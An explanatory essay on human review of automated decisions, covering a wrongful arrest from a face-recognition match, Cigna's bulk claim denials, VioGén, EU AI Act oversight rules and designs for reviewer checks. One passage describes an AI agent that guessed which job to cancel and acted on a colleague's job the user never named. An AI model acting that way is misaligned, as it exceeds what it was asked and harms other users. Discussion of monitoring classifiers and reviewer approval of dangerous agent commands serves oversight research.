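| 24–25 August | A prosecutor and then a magistrate approve it | The written request, without the video |
| 9 January 2020 | Officers arrest Williams outside his home | The warrant |

Williams spent about 30 hours in custody. When he held the still up beside his face during an interview, the officers realised that he was not the man in it. Prosecutors dropped the charges two weeks after the arrest.

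The analyst had a chance to catch the error when she found an old photo of Williams and no recent one. The detective had better chances, because he could look for evidence that did not depend on a face. According to the complaint, Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft. Police also had a number plate they associated with the thief, but nothing connected it to Williams. A salesperson had spoken to the thief for about 25 seconds in good light, but Shinola did not want to make its employees appear in court, and the detective turned to the contractor instead.

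### A line-up built from a match

The line-up looked like independent confirmation. An identification is useful to the extent that a witness is more likely to pick the suspect if he is guilty than if he is innocent:

strength = P(witness picks suspect, if guilty) / P(witness picks suspect, if innocent)

Suppose witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60 per cent of the time, and pick somebody 60 per cent of the time when the culprit is not in the line-up. In a fair line-up of six, witnesses pick an innocent suspect in a sixth of those mistaken choices, or 10 per cent of the time, so the strength of the identification is 6 (60/10). But a search of a large database can find an innocent man who looks much more like the culprit than the other five do. If witnesses pick him 50 per cent of the time, the strength falls to 1.2 (60/50).

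James Craig, Detroit's police chief at the time, estimated that face recognition by itself would misidentify people 96 per cent of the time. If 4 per cent of leads are right, an identification from a fair line-up would raise the probability of guilt to 20 per cent, while one from a line-up built from a match would raise it to about 5 per cent. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls the second kind of line-up "rigged". Craig's figure is an estimate and the line-up figures are invented, but they illustrate how an identification can look convincing in a warrant request while adding almost no evidence.

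Williams's line-up was probably even weaker evidence, because the contractor had no memory of the thief. She repeated the analyst's comparison of a poor image with a licence photo, and she knew that a computer had already found a match. This is strong dependence, in which one checker's failure makes the next checker's failure more likely.

### How often people choose the wrong face

The analyst's mistake was not unusual. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues tested people on the kind of list that Australian passport staff check for fraud. Each participant saw a passport photo above eight faces that commercial software had selected from a database of more than a million. They had to find the same person or say that the person was not there. Half the lists contained an earlier photo of the person, often taken many years before.

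In the main comparison, participants judged 180 lists, with up to 18 seconds for each.

| Group | Number of people | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who check such lists as one of many duties | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Always answering "not there" would have scored 50 per cent, slightly more than the students or the ordinary staff scored, but would never catch a fraud. The staff had between two months and 26 years of experience in the job, which was unrelated to their accuracy. An earlier study by White, Kemp and colleagues, *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), found that passport officers wrongly accepted 14 per cent of fraudulent photos even with the person in front of them.

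Experience may help so little because staff rarely find out when they were wrong. The specialists did better, but the experiment cannot show whether this came from training, feedback from colleagues or natural ability. They chose fewer wrong faces but missed matching faces about as often as everyone else, so hiring specialists would do more to prevent false accusations than to find fraud.

Individual scores ranged from 20 to 85 per cent, which suggests that employers should choose staff by test results rather than seniority. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* describes such a test, built from real passport photos, for choosing who checks the lists.

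These error rates do not carry over directly to police work. Passport photos are much clearer than a still from a ceiling camera, but a police analyst can take longer than 18 seconds and can decline to choose anyone. White and colleagues also shuffled the eight faces. In Michigan, the closest match comes first, and each photo has a similarity score out of 1,000 beneath it. The order and scores may influence the analyst before she compares the faces.

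### What a displayed match does to the person checking it

Experiments suggest that a displayed match influences people. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), people compared pairs of faces that already carried a label such as "same" or "different", and they made more errors when the label was wrong.

John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin investigated the reason in an experiment with 376 volunteers, reported in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020). The labels changed how much resemblance people required before accepting a pair as a match, but did not make them worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones. The effect was the same whether the volunteers thought a label came from a computer or another person. This is a problem for peer review like Michigan's, because a colleague who receives a report that names a lead is in effect looking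 at a pair of photos labelled "same".

Similarity scores may have a comparable effect. In *Cognitive bias affects perception and decision-making in simulated facial recognition searches* (2025), 149 people compared a culprit's face with three candidates randomly assigned high, medium or low confidence scores. Participants tended to think the candidate with the high score looked most like the culprit. The Michigan analyst testified that she does not look at the scores. That may be true, but they are directly below the photos, and hiding them until she has made her comparison would be more reliable than her effort to ignore them.

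### Detroit's new rules and the arrests since

Detroit paid Williams $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The settlement, which appears in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), also changed how the city's police use face recognition:

- Officers may request a search only for serious violent crimes and first-degree home invasion, so the theft of the watches would not qualify.
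- Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off each lead. Their paperwork must give the date of the matching photo and list any other photos of the same person in the database.
- Police may not hold a line-up because of a match alone, and a match combined with a line-up is never enough for a warrant.
- The officer running a line-up must not know who the suspect is. Witnesses see one photo at a time and must not learn that there was a match.

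The settlement also bans the matching photo from line-ups, but this would not have helped Williams, because the detective had used his newer licence photo. The requirement for independent evidence and the list of other photos would each have helped much more. The list would have shown examiners and prosecutors that a more recent picture of Williams had not matched. Police also had to audit earlier arrests and warrants that followed a match, going back to 2017. The court can enforce the settlement until June 2028.

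Similar cases continue to emerge elsewhere. In September 2026, a Tennessee woman who had spent six months in jail sued police in North Dakota, alleging that they treated a match as probable cause without corroborating it (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). In Jacksonville, Florida, a 38-year-old father lost his freedom and $45,000, according to Payne (2026) in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*. In *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, McConvey (2026) blames the city's wrongful arrests on police also treating a match as probable cause.

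In Jacksonville Beach, police arrested a man named Dillon in 2023 for allegedly trying to lure a child away from a restaurant. He told them he had been more than 300 miles away. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports that police used the facial recognition match as the key evidence against his alibi. They should have used the alibi to test the match, since the alibi did not depend on what he looked like. Dillon was later cleared and joined an ACLU lawsuit in June 2026.

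A federal judge in Kentucky ruled on 6 November 2026 that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Police in Florence had arrested the plaintiff, Alain Vizcay Osorio, in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed he had not been at the bank. The ruling allows his lawsuit to continue and denies the detective immunity at this stage, but it does not decide whether the detective is liable (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026).

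According to Osorio's complaint, Florence's policy already treated matches only as leads. Detroit's lead report carried the same warning in 2019. Such a warning lets investigators decide for themselves when they have done enough, whereas Detroit's new rules require them to document separate evidence and get two supervisors to approve the request. It is too early to tell how well the new rules work. CBS News counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years, but nobody can calculate an error rate from that count without knowing how many searches police run and how many innocent people never proved their innocence.

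### The right decision about the wrong object

The Michigan analyst looked at the right photographs and misjudged them. A doctor who chooses the right drug and dose for a patient, but has another patient's record open, makes a different kind of error that can look the same afterwards. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the decision would have been correct for the patient or photographs the person had in mind. The doctor's prescription would have been correct, but the analyst's judgment was wrong even for the photographs she meant to compare.

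One case can contain both errors. Because of the analyst's misjudgement, officers with a signed warrant carried out an otherwise ordinary arrest on the wrong man. The distinction between them matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Making the analyst retype the name on the licence would not have helped, because she would have correctly typed "Robert Williams".

Retyping a patient's details does help doctors avoid ordering for the wrong patient. Jason Adelman and co-workers studied these errors by searching hospital records for orders that a clinician entered for one patient, quickly cancelled and then entered for another. Of the 223 such events they checked, 170 were real wrong-patient orders. They then ran a randomised trial, published in 2013, with 4,028 clinicians and about 900,000 ordering sessions. An alert that displayed the patient's identity and asked for confirmation reduced the odds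 of an error by 16 per cent, while making clinicians enter the patient's initials, sex and age reduced them by 40 per cent. Clinicians can dismiss an alert out of habit, but to type a patient's age they have to check or remember whose record is open.

Limiting clinicians to one open record did not detectably reduce wrong-patient errors in a 2019 trial by Adelman and co-workers, which randomly assigned 3,356 clinicians to open either one record at a time or up to four. Errors occurred in 90.7 of every 100,000 ordering sessions with the one-record limit and 88.0 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinicians who were allowed four records had only one open in about two thirds of their sessions, so the two groups worked more alike than their limits suggest. Still, a hazard analysis team that blames wrong-object errors on "two open windows", as in the refund example, should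 not assume that closing one will fix them.

Both trials counted only errors that the clinician noticed and corrected within minutes. Errors that nobody noticed probably did more harm, and the trials cannot show directly whether retyping prevents those too.

Software agents can also act on the wrong object, as in the "cancel my job" incident that Anthropic describes. The user's decision to cancel was sound, but the agent guessed which job to cancel by picking the closest name on a shared group of computers. A search for the closest name, like a search for the closest face, can return a result even when the right one is missing.

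Anthropic's classifier is supposed to block such deletions because the user never named that particular job. If the request goes to a person instead, she can't check it from a prompt that shows only a job number. A better prompt would show the job's owner, name and start time, and could require her to type the name before a deletion. Permissions that let the agent delete only the user's own jobs would protect her colleagues' jobs even when she isn't paying attention, though the agent could still delete the wrong one of hers.

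### Europe's two-person rule

Under Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, an organisation may not act on a remote biometric identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement adds to the duties that the rest of Article 14 sets for high-risk systems. Remote biometric identification systems identify people without their active involvement by comparing them with a database. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as a gate that compares a traveller with her own passport.

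The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, so lawmakers can exempt the police, whose mistakes can put people in jail. Even then, Article 26 still forbids police from basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the output of an after-the-fact search.

The two-person rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, moves the date for this group of systems to 2 December 2027.

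Michigan's procedure in 2019 might have satisfied a loose reading of the rule, since two people from the state police unit agreed on Williams. It is harder to argue that they verified the match separately, because the second person saw only the face that the first had chosen. A stricter procedure would give the second examiner the probe image and the full lists without revealing that choice, though both examiners would still be relying on the same blurred image.

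## Doctors and officials who sign off automated decisions in bulk

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, reportedly rejected patients' claims without opening their files, unlike the Michigan analyst, who compared two faces feature by feature before she named the wrong man. In March 2023, ProPublica and another news organisation, The Capitol Forum, described the system that allowed this, using internal documents and interviews with former staff. Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis".

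After a patient has a test, the physician bills Cigna with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis, and software checks whether Cigna's coverage policy accepts that diagnosis as a reason for the test. If it does, Cigna pays automatically. If not, the claim joins a batch for a medical director (a doctor Cigna employs to review claims), who signs the denials electronically. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so the signature matters legally. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing fifty denials took ten seconds.

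Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total, according to the documents. Three directors signed at least 264,000 of the denials. The busiest signed 121,000. If she had worked 320 hours in those two months and done nothing else, she would have had at most 9.5 seconds for each. Cigna disputes the 1.2-second average, but the 9.5-second limit is based only on the number of denials and the assumed hours.

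One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor suspected that a lack of vitamin D was causing his bone pain. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay, calling the test not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

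### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that the software is neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm, and that nobody goes without care because the review happens after treatment. In an undated fact sheet, Cigna adds that it automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims that go through PxDx, that physicians can resubmit a claim with a different code, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. According to Cigna's lawyers in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a medical director reviews the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information from the claim, and approves the denial if she agrees with it. The lawyers call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but give no alternative.

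Most of this is compatible with ProPublica's account. If the 300,000 denials were 6 per cent of the claims that PxDx screened, Cigna automatically paid about 4.7 million others in the same two months. The system could speed up payment for most patients while the doctor's signature meant very little for the rest. The two sides do disagree about whether the doctors examined the claims they denied. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews them.

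Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their health plans required a medical director to decide whether a treatment was necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors' sign-off met this requirement. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected this argument. The judge wrote that the plans' plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". On a motion to dismiss, he had to accept the patients' allegations as true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified plan terms that covered their treatment. He also found that three of the six patients' claims had never gone through PxDx.

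Cigna (2025), in its formal answer to the complaint, again denied that PxDx is an algorithm but admitted using it to determine whether some services are medically necessary. Another patient left the case in August 2026, leaving two, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month, in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides proposed that the patients have until 29 October to ask to represent a wider class, with written arguments continuing until March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. The claims about breach of duty and unfair competition are still undecided, as is how long the doctors spent.

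### Why attentive people sign

Muney told ProPublica that Cigna used to pay many small claims because reviewing them cost more than paying. Ordinarily, a nurse and then a medical director handled a denial, which could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that doing so would add 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. At $200 each, individual reviews of those denials would have cost about $3.6 million, so the saving depended on doctors not reviewing each claim.

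Staffing supports the same conclusion. Reviewing 300,000 claims at two minutes each would take 10,000 hours, the full working time of about 31 doctors for two months. Muney said manual review would require hiring many more medical directors.

A doctor who signed without opening the file would be doing what the workflow required, as with the retailer's rule for small refunds. A HAZOP team would find the missing check only if it based the design intent on the promise to patients that a medical director would decide.

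Cigna also sends each medical director a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases she has cleared. ProPublica does not report that anyone lost pay or a job for being slow, and Cigna denies any incentive to reject claims. But a doctor gets no credit in a count of cleared cases for stopping a bad denial.

A quota can limit how often a reviewer overrides the software, even when she reads every file. Suppose a benefits official has to finish 40 files in a seven-hour day. Reading a file properly takes 10 minutes, and overriding the software takes another 20, because she has to write a justification and get a supervisor to sign it. Reading takes 400 of her 420 minutes, so she has time for only one override, or 2.5 per cent of the files. If the software is wrong in a fifth of the files, she may notice all eight errors and still have to approve seven of them to meet the quota.

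The fear of blame can have a similar effect. An official who overrides the software puts her own name and reasons on the decision, while one who approves its output is following a system her employer chose. If she expects four times as much blame for a wrong override as for a wrong approval, she can best avoid blame by overriding only when she is more than 80 per cent sure the software is wrong. To make as few errors as possible, she would override whenever she was more than 50 per cent sure.

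### VioGén and Polish job centres

Spanish police use the VioGén system to estimate the danger to women who report domestic violence. An officer asks a set list of questions and enters the answers, and the software produces a risk level that determines how much protection the woman receives. Officers may change the level, but they keep it in 95 per cent of cases, according to *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that examines algorithms.

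Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024) recounts the case of Lobna Hemid, whom the software rated at low risk in Madrid in 2022. The police accepted the rating and sent her home without further protection. They held her husband that night, but he left custody the next day and killed her seven weeks later. The case shows how much can depend on accepting one rating, but a single case can't show how often officers should have rejected the software's ratings.

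Fear of blame should make these officers more likely to raise the risk level, since an unnecessary patrol is easier to defend than a murder they failed to prevent. Workload may have the opposite effect, because a higher level means more work for the police. According to a summary of Eticas' findings in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm from AI, officers raise the level in 5 per cent of cases and do so less often when they feel overworked. The summary also says that officers who lack clear instructions on when to intervene may treat similar women differently.

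Spain's interior ministry dismissed the audit because it rested on 31 interviews, compared with more than five million risk assessments since 2007, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Eticas concedes that its sample was not representative, so the interviews are weak evidence about women's experiences in general. But the ministry had refused Eticas access to the databases, which could have shown how often officers changed scores and under what conditions. *Spain overhauls 'VioGén' programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (Spain in English, 2025) reports that the government has since announced significant updates to VioGén.

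Poland gave its officials less freedom to disagree. From 2014 to 2019, software in job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, reports that 2 per cent fell into the first profile, 65 per cent into the second and 33 per cent into the third, and that the rules made it difficult to change a person's profile. *How context matters* (2025) studied the officials who used the software and found that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology shaped their oversight. Earlier research had concentrated on the limits of human thinking. If the rules discourage officials from changing profiles, reducing automation bias will not lead to many more changes.

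### What an override rate can show

The 95 per cent figure sounds damning, but a low override rate does not prove rubber-stamping. Suppose an AI system decides 10,000 cases and gets 2 per cent wrong. A perfect reviewer overrides exactly those 200, so she agrees with the system 98 per cent of the time. Other reviewers can produce the same rate:

| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors corrected | Sound decisions spoiled | Wrong decisions at the end |
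|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every error | 200 (2%) | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds half the errors and rejects 100 sound decisions | 200 (2%) | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Overrides 2% at random | 200 (2%) | 4 | 196 | 392 |
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

The second reviewer works hard and leaves as many wrong decisions as the one who signs everything. The third nearly doubles them. In general:

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

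Here *e* is the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of sound decisions that she wrongly rejects. The override rate alone cannot determine all three. A target such as "override at least 5 per cent" would be harmful for this system, because even a perfect reviewer would have to reject 300 sound decisions to meet it.

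For VioGén, *e* is hard even to define. Techdirt quotes Spanish figures indicating that about 14 per cent of women whom the software rated at low risk later reported further harm. Those ratings were not necessarily wrong, because a low risk is not zero. An officer could improve on the software only if she knew something about a particular woman that the questionnaire had missed. The right override rate might therefore be well above or well below 5 per cent.

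The software's errors do not become rarer when officers are busy, yet officers reportedly raise fewer scores when they are overworked. If this effect is real and the cases are otherwise similar, officers are probably missing some changes they would have made with more time.

### Evidence that would prove rubber-stamping

The override rate at Cigna is unknown because ProPublica's figures count the denials doctors signed, not the flagged claims they released. The time per case is better evidence. People read roughly four words a second, so 1.2 seconds per case allows about five words. An employer can find the minimum reading time for its own cases by timing a competent person who reads only what the decision requires. Times far below that minimum prove that the reviewer did not read the material.

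An average can mislead, however, so an investigator needs the time spent on each claim. A doctor who read one claim in a hundred for a minute and passed the others in 0.6 seconds each would also average 1.2 seconds. If fifty claims have the same mismatch, a doctor might check the coverage rule once and reasonably apply it to all of them. Cigna may have this kind of review of the rule in mind, but at 1.2 seconds per claim the doctor would not have had time to consider each of the fifty patients as well.

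Access logs can be even clearer evidence. If the facts that could change a decision are in the patient's file and the log shows that the reviewer never opened it, she omitted the check, no matter how long she looked at the summary. Opening the file doesn't prove that she did the check, because she may not have read it.

A supervisor can measure *c* directly by planting wrong decisions in a reviewer's queue. If the reviewer approves 28 of 30, she catches about 7 per cent of such errors, and the true figure is very unlikely to be above 22 per cent. The test is fair only if she could have detected the errors from the material in front of her. Otherwise it shows a fault in the workflow and does not measure her diligence.

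Successful appeals are much weaker evidence. According to ProPublica, a congressional committee pointed out in May 2023 that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans (privately run plans mainly for older people) appeal about one in five refusals of advance approval and win about 80 per cent of those appeals. But people with good cases are more likely to appeal, and advance approval is a different process from PxDx. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. Even if four in five of them won, that would show errors in 4 per cent of the denials and leave the 95 per cent that weren't appealed unexamined.

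### What the law requires of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

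Awareness is a modest safeguard, since it did not stop Skitka's students from following many wrong instructions. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. "Necessary support" could include enough time, but courts have not yet interpreted the phrase. The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as public benefits and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

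The Act might not cover PxDx even if Cigna used it in Europe, because software that only applies rules written by people generally does not count as AI. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does cover such software. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for some contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. A separate directive sets a similar rule for the police.

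Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, organisations have a reason to add a human signature. European data protection authorities anticipated this, and their guidelines require meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By that reasoning, Article 22 may still apply when an official signs off the decision but nearly always follows the score.

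California's law is more specific about what a reviewer has to do. Its Health and Safety Code already allowed only licensed physicians and other qualified health professionals to deny care as medically unnecessary. An amendment in force since January 2025 adds that the professional must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances. The amendment applies to "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer cannot escape it by arguing that its software is not an algorithm. The patients' case against Cigna relies on the older provision. State insurance law generally does not apply to health plans that large employers fund themselves, which leaves many American workers outside the rule.

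### Do these rules legitimise flawed systems?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He found that they assume people can do things that the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably, such as judging the quality of an algorithm's advice and correcting its errors. Green argues that the policies therefore fail to protect people, and that they make governments more comfortable using faulty systems because everyone can point to the human in the loop. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the frontline worker rather than on the officials who bought the system.

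The Cigna case fits much of this. A doctor's signature on van Terheyden's letter made a mismatch of codes look like a medical judgment. A former official who helped devise PxDx told ProPublica that some executives feared it was in a "legal gray zone", but the legal department approved it. Without doctors to sign, the company would have had to defend fully automatic denials in states that require a doctor's review.

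The same case is also a good reply to Green. The patients could challenge PxDx because their plans promised them a decision by a medical director, and the judge let part of their case proceed on that basis. Without that promise, they would have had little to sue over. A rule about human review can help people challenge a sham review if they can find out what the reviewer did. Most people can't find this out, and these patients learned much of it from leaked documents.

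Defenders of the AI Act can also point out that it requires risk management, accuracy and testing in addition to human oversight. Reviewers do sometimes catch serious errors, and the physicians in the intensive-care study caught most of the unsafe doses. Green's criticism is therefore much stronger against rules that require only a person's presence than against California's rule, which specifies what the person must consider. But that rule would still fail if insurers gave their doctors 84 seconds to review a file that takes ten minutes.

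Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review. But the public review could become a formality too, particularly if a small board has to approve dozens of systems a year.

Collecting some of the evidence need not be expensive. Cigna could have asked independent doctors to read the patients' files and review 400 of the claims that PxDx flagged. At $200 a review, this would have cost $80,000, while Cigna expected to save $2.4 million a year on the nerve test alone. If the doctors had found 2 per cent of the denials unjustified, the true rate would probably have been between 1 and 4 per cent.

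## Which designs of review hold up

An institution that tests its planned oversight, as Green proposes, may find that its reviewers catch very little. People in the coding-agent study refused only 13.6 per cent of clearly dangerous commands. The institution can change what reviewers see, when they see it, how much they have to review and what happens if they do nothing, instead of telling them to be careful.

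Seven common review designs differ in how they affect omitted checks, rubber-stamping, timing errors and wrong-object errors. The ratings below rest partly on judgement, because few studies have compared two designs on the same task.

| Design | Omitted check | Rubber-stamping | Timing error | Wrong-object error | Problem it introduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the AI's advice | Helps | Helps | No help | Little help | People reject good advice too |
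| Second reviewer | Helps if both must act | Little help if she sees the first verdict | Adds delay | Helps if she looks up the item herself | Each relies on the other |
| Planted errors | Reveals it | Reveals it, and may reduce it | No help | Reveals it if some planted errors are swapped items | False alarms, and planted errors that escape |
| Fewer, larger approvals | Helps | Helps if each approval needs a real decision | Mixed | Depends on the display | Partial checks |
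| Automated first check | Helps a lot | Helps a lot with obvious errors | Helps a lot | Weak where intent matters | People never see what it misses |
| Safe default | Limits the harm | No help | Helps with late answers | No help | Stalled work |
| Waiting period and undo | Gives a second chance | Gives a second chance | Helps a lot | Helps if somebody notices | People rely on the undo |

### Deciding before seeing the AI's advice

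If a radiologist has to record her own reading before the software shows its suggestion, she must look at the scan and can then compare the suggestion with her reading. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the same arrangement for people who oversee AI agents, and add that it leaves an audit trail.

The intensive-care physicians who stopped 83 per cent of unsafe doses had all prescribed their own dose first. But no group in that study saw the AI's advice from the start, so we cannot tell how much prescribing first helped. Riccardo Fogliato and co-workers ran a more direct test in *Who Goes First?* (2022), in which 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record provisional findings before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording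 provisional findings did not lengthen the task.

Deciding first therefore seems to make people more stubborn in general, but no better at recognising bad advice. That is useful if the AI is often wrong, but it could lower accuracy if the AI is nearly always right. Mitchell and colleagues also cite initial evidence that people dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so users may resist deciding first.

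The design is hard to apply to coding agents because programmers cannot predict each command. They could write general rules in advance, but Yan's participants who did so later approved more of the excessive actions they were asked about. The first decision probably has to be about the same item that the AI has judged.

Some reviewers will get round the requirement to decide first. An official with a quota can enter "no problem" for every file and then copy the software's answer, although a log of identical first answers would make this fairly easy to detect. Deciding first also does little to help a doctor who has the wrong patient's record open, because she and the software may both be assessing the wrong patient.

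### A second reviewer

How much a second reviewer adds depends on how closely their failures are linked to the first reviewer's, which is called dependence. The best-known way to calculate the effect of dependence is part of the nuclear industry's Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*.

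Let *N* be the probability that a second checker misses a problem when the first check does not affect her. THERP gives five formulas for the probability that she misses it when the first checker has also missed it. The last two columns show the results for two people who each miss 86.4 per cent of dangerous commands, as the testers did.

| Dependence | Chance that the second checker misses, given that the first did | With *N* = 0.864 | Share the pair catches |
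|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 86.4% | 25.4% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 87.1% | 24.8% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 88.3% | 23.7% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 93.2% | 19.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 13.6% |

Even two fully independent reviewers would miss three in four commands. It would take about 15 such reviewers to match the classifier, which catches 89 per cent.

Dependence between checkers matters much more when the checkers are good. If each misses 5 per cent of problems, an independent pair misses 0.25 per cent, but a highly dependent pair misses 2.6 per cent, about ten times as many. An organisation with poor reviewers should therefore improve the review first. Once its reviewers are good, it has a lot to gain from having them work independently.

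The dependence levels have a weak basis. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that each formula is a weighted average of *N* and a failure probability of 1. The weight on certain failure is 5 per cent at low dependence, 14.3 per cent at moderate and 50 per cent at high. The handbook documented no basis for these weights and recommended revising them, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

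Yang and Park estimated the weight from the errors of student operators starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, it ranged from 20 to 100 per cent. Each estimate rests on 12 to 16 trials and only one or two joint failures, and the same student performed both actions in a pair. The results are therefore little evidence of how a colleague's check depends on the one before it. But they suggest that dependence is lower when two actions use different parts of the display, which is consistent with giving a second reviewer a different source of evidence.

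THERP also leaves out the possibility that a second reviewer makes the first less careful. If two independent reviewers each relax because the other is there, and each misses 93 per cent instead of 86.4 per cent, together they catch 13.5 per cent, no more than one reviewer working alone.

Experiments suggest that this risk is real. In *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues compared professional aircrews with pilots flying alone and found that automation bias persisted in the crews. Dietlind Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) found that people who shared the monitoring of an automated process with a partner cross-checked it less than people who worked alone, and that the pairs did no better overall than individuals.

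Breast screening is a more encouraging precedent. In *Computer Aids and Human Second Reading* (2008), Paul Taylor and Henry Potts pooled studies of double reading and found that two readers, with a procedure for settling disagreements, detected modestly more cancers than one reader and recalled fewer women for further tests. A mammogram reader has a well-defined task and must produce her own reading, whereas someone who shares a monitoring job can leave it to her partner.

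A second reviewer should therefore receive the item without the first verdict and record her own judgement. To catch wrong-object errors, she also has to look up the patient, order or account herself. Michigan's peer review of the Williams match did not reliably meet either requirement. Two full reviews take twice the working time, and there is no time for a second review when a safety driver has two seconds to brake.

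### Planted errors and the trouble with rare ones

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when one image in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

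Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013). The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12 per cent. This is a serious problem for AI review because errors become rarer as a system improves.

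Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggest that people who rarely see a target demand stronger evidence before they report one. Several attempts to change this standard failed, but short retraining sessions with frequent targets and full feedback worked. After these sessions, people kept a better standard while targets were rare and they received no feedback.

Planted errors may work in a similar way. Mitchell and colleagues suggest inserting known errors into an agent's output and giving reviewers who miss one a break, different work or retraining. If 10 decisions in 10,000 are wrong, an office would have to plant about 90 more to raise the error rate to 1 per cent. That would add a lot of false work, and people would still miss many errors at that rate. A practice session of 40 cases, half of them wrong, would probably improve attention more, and the office could then plant a few errors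 in the ordinary queue to check whether the improvement had lasted.

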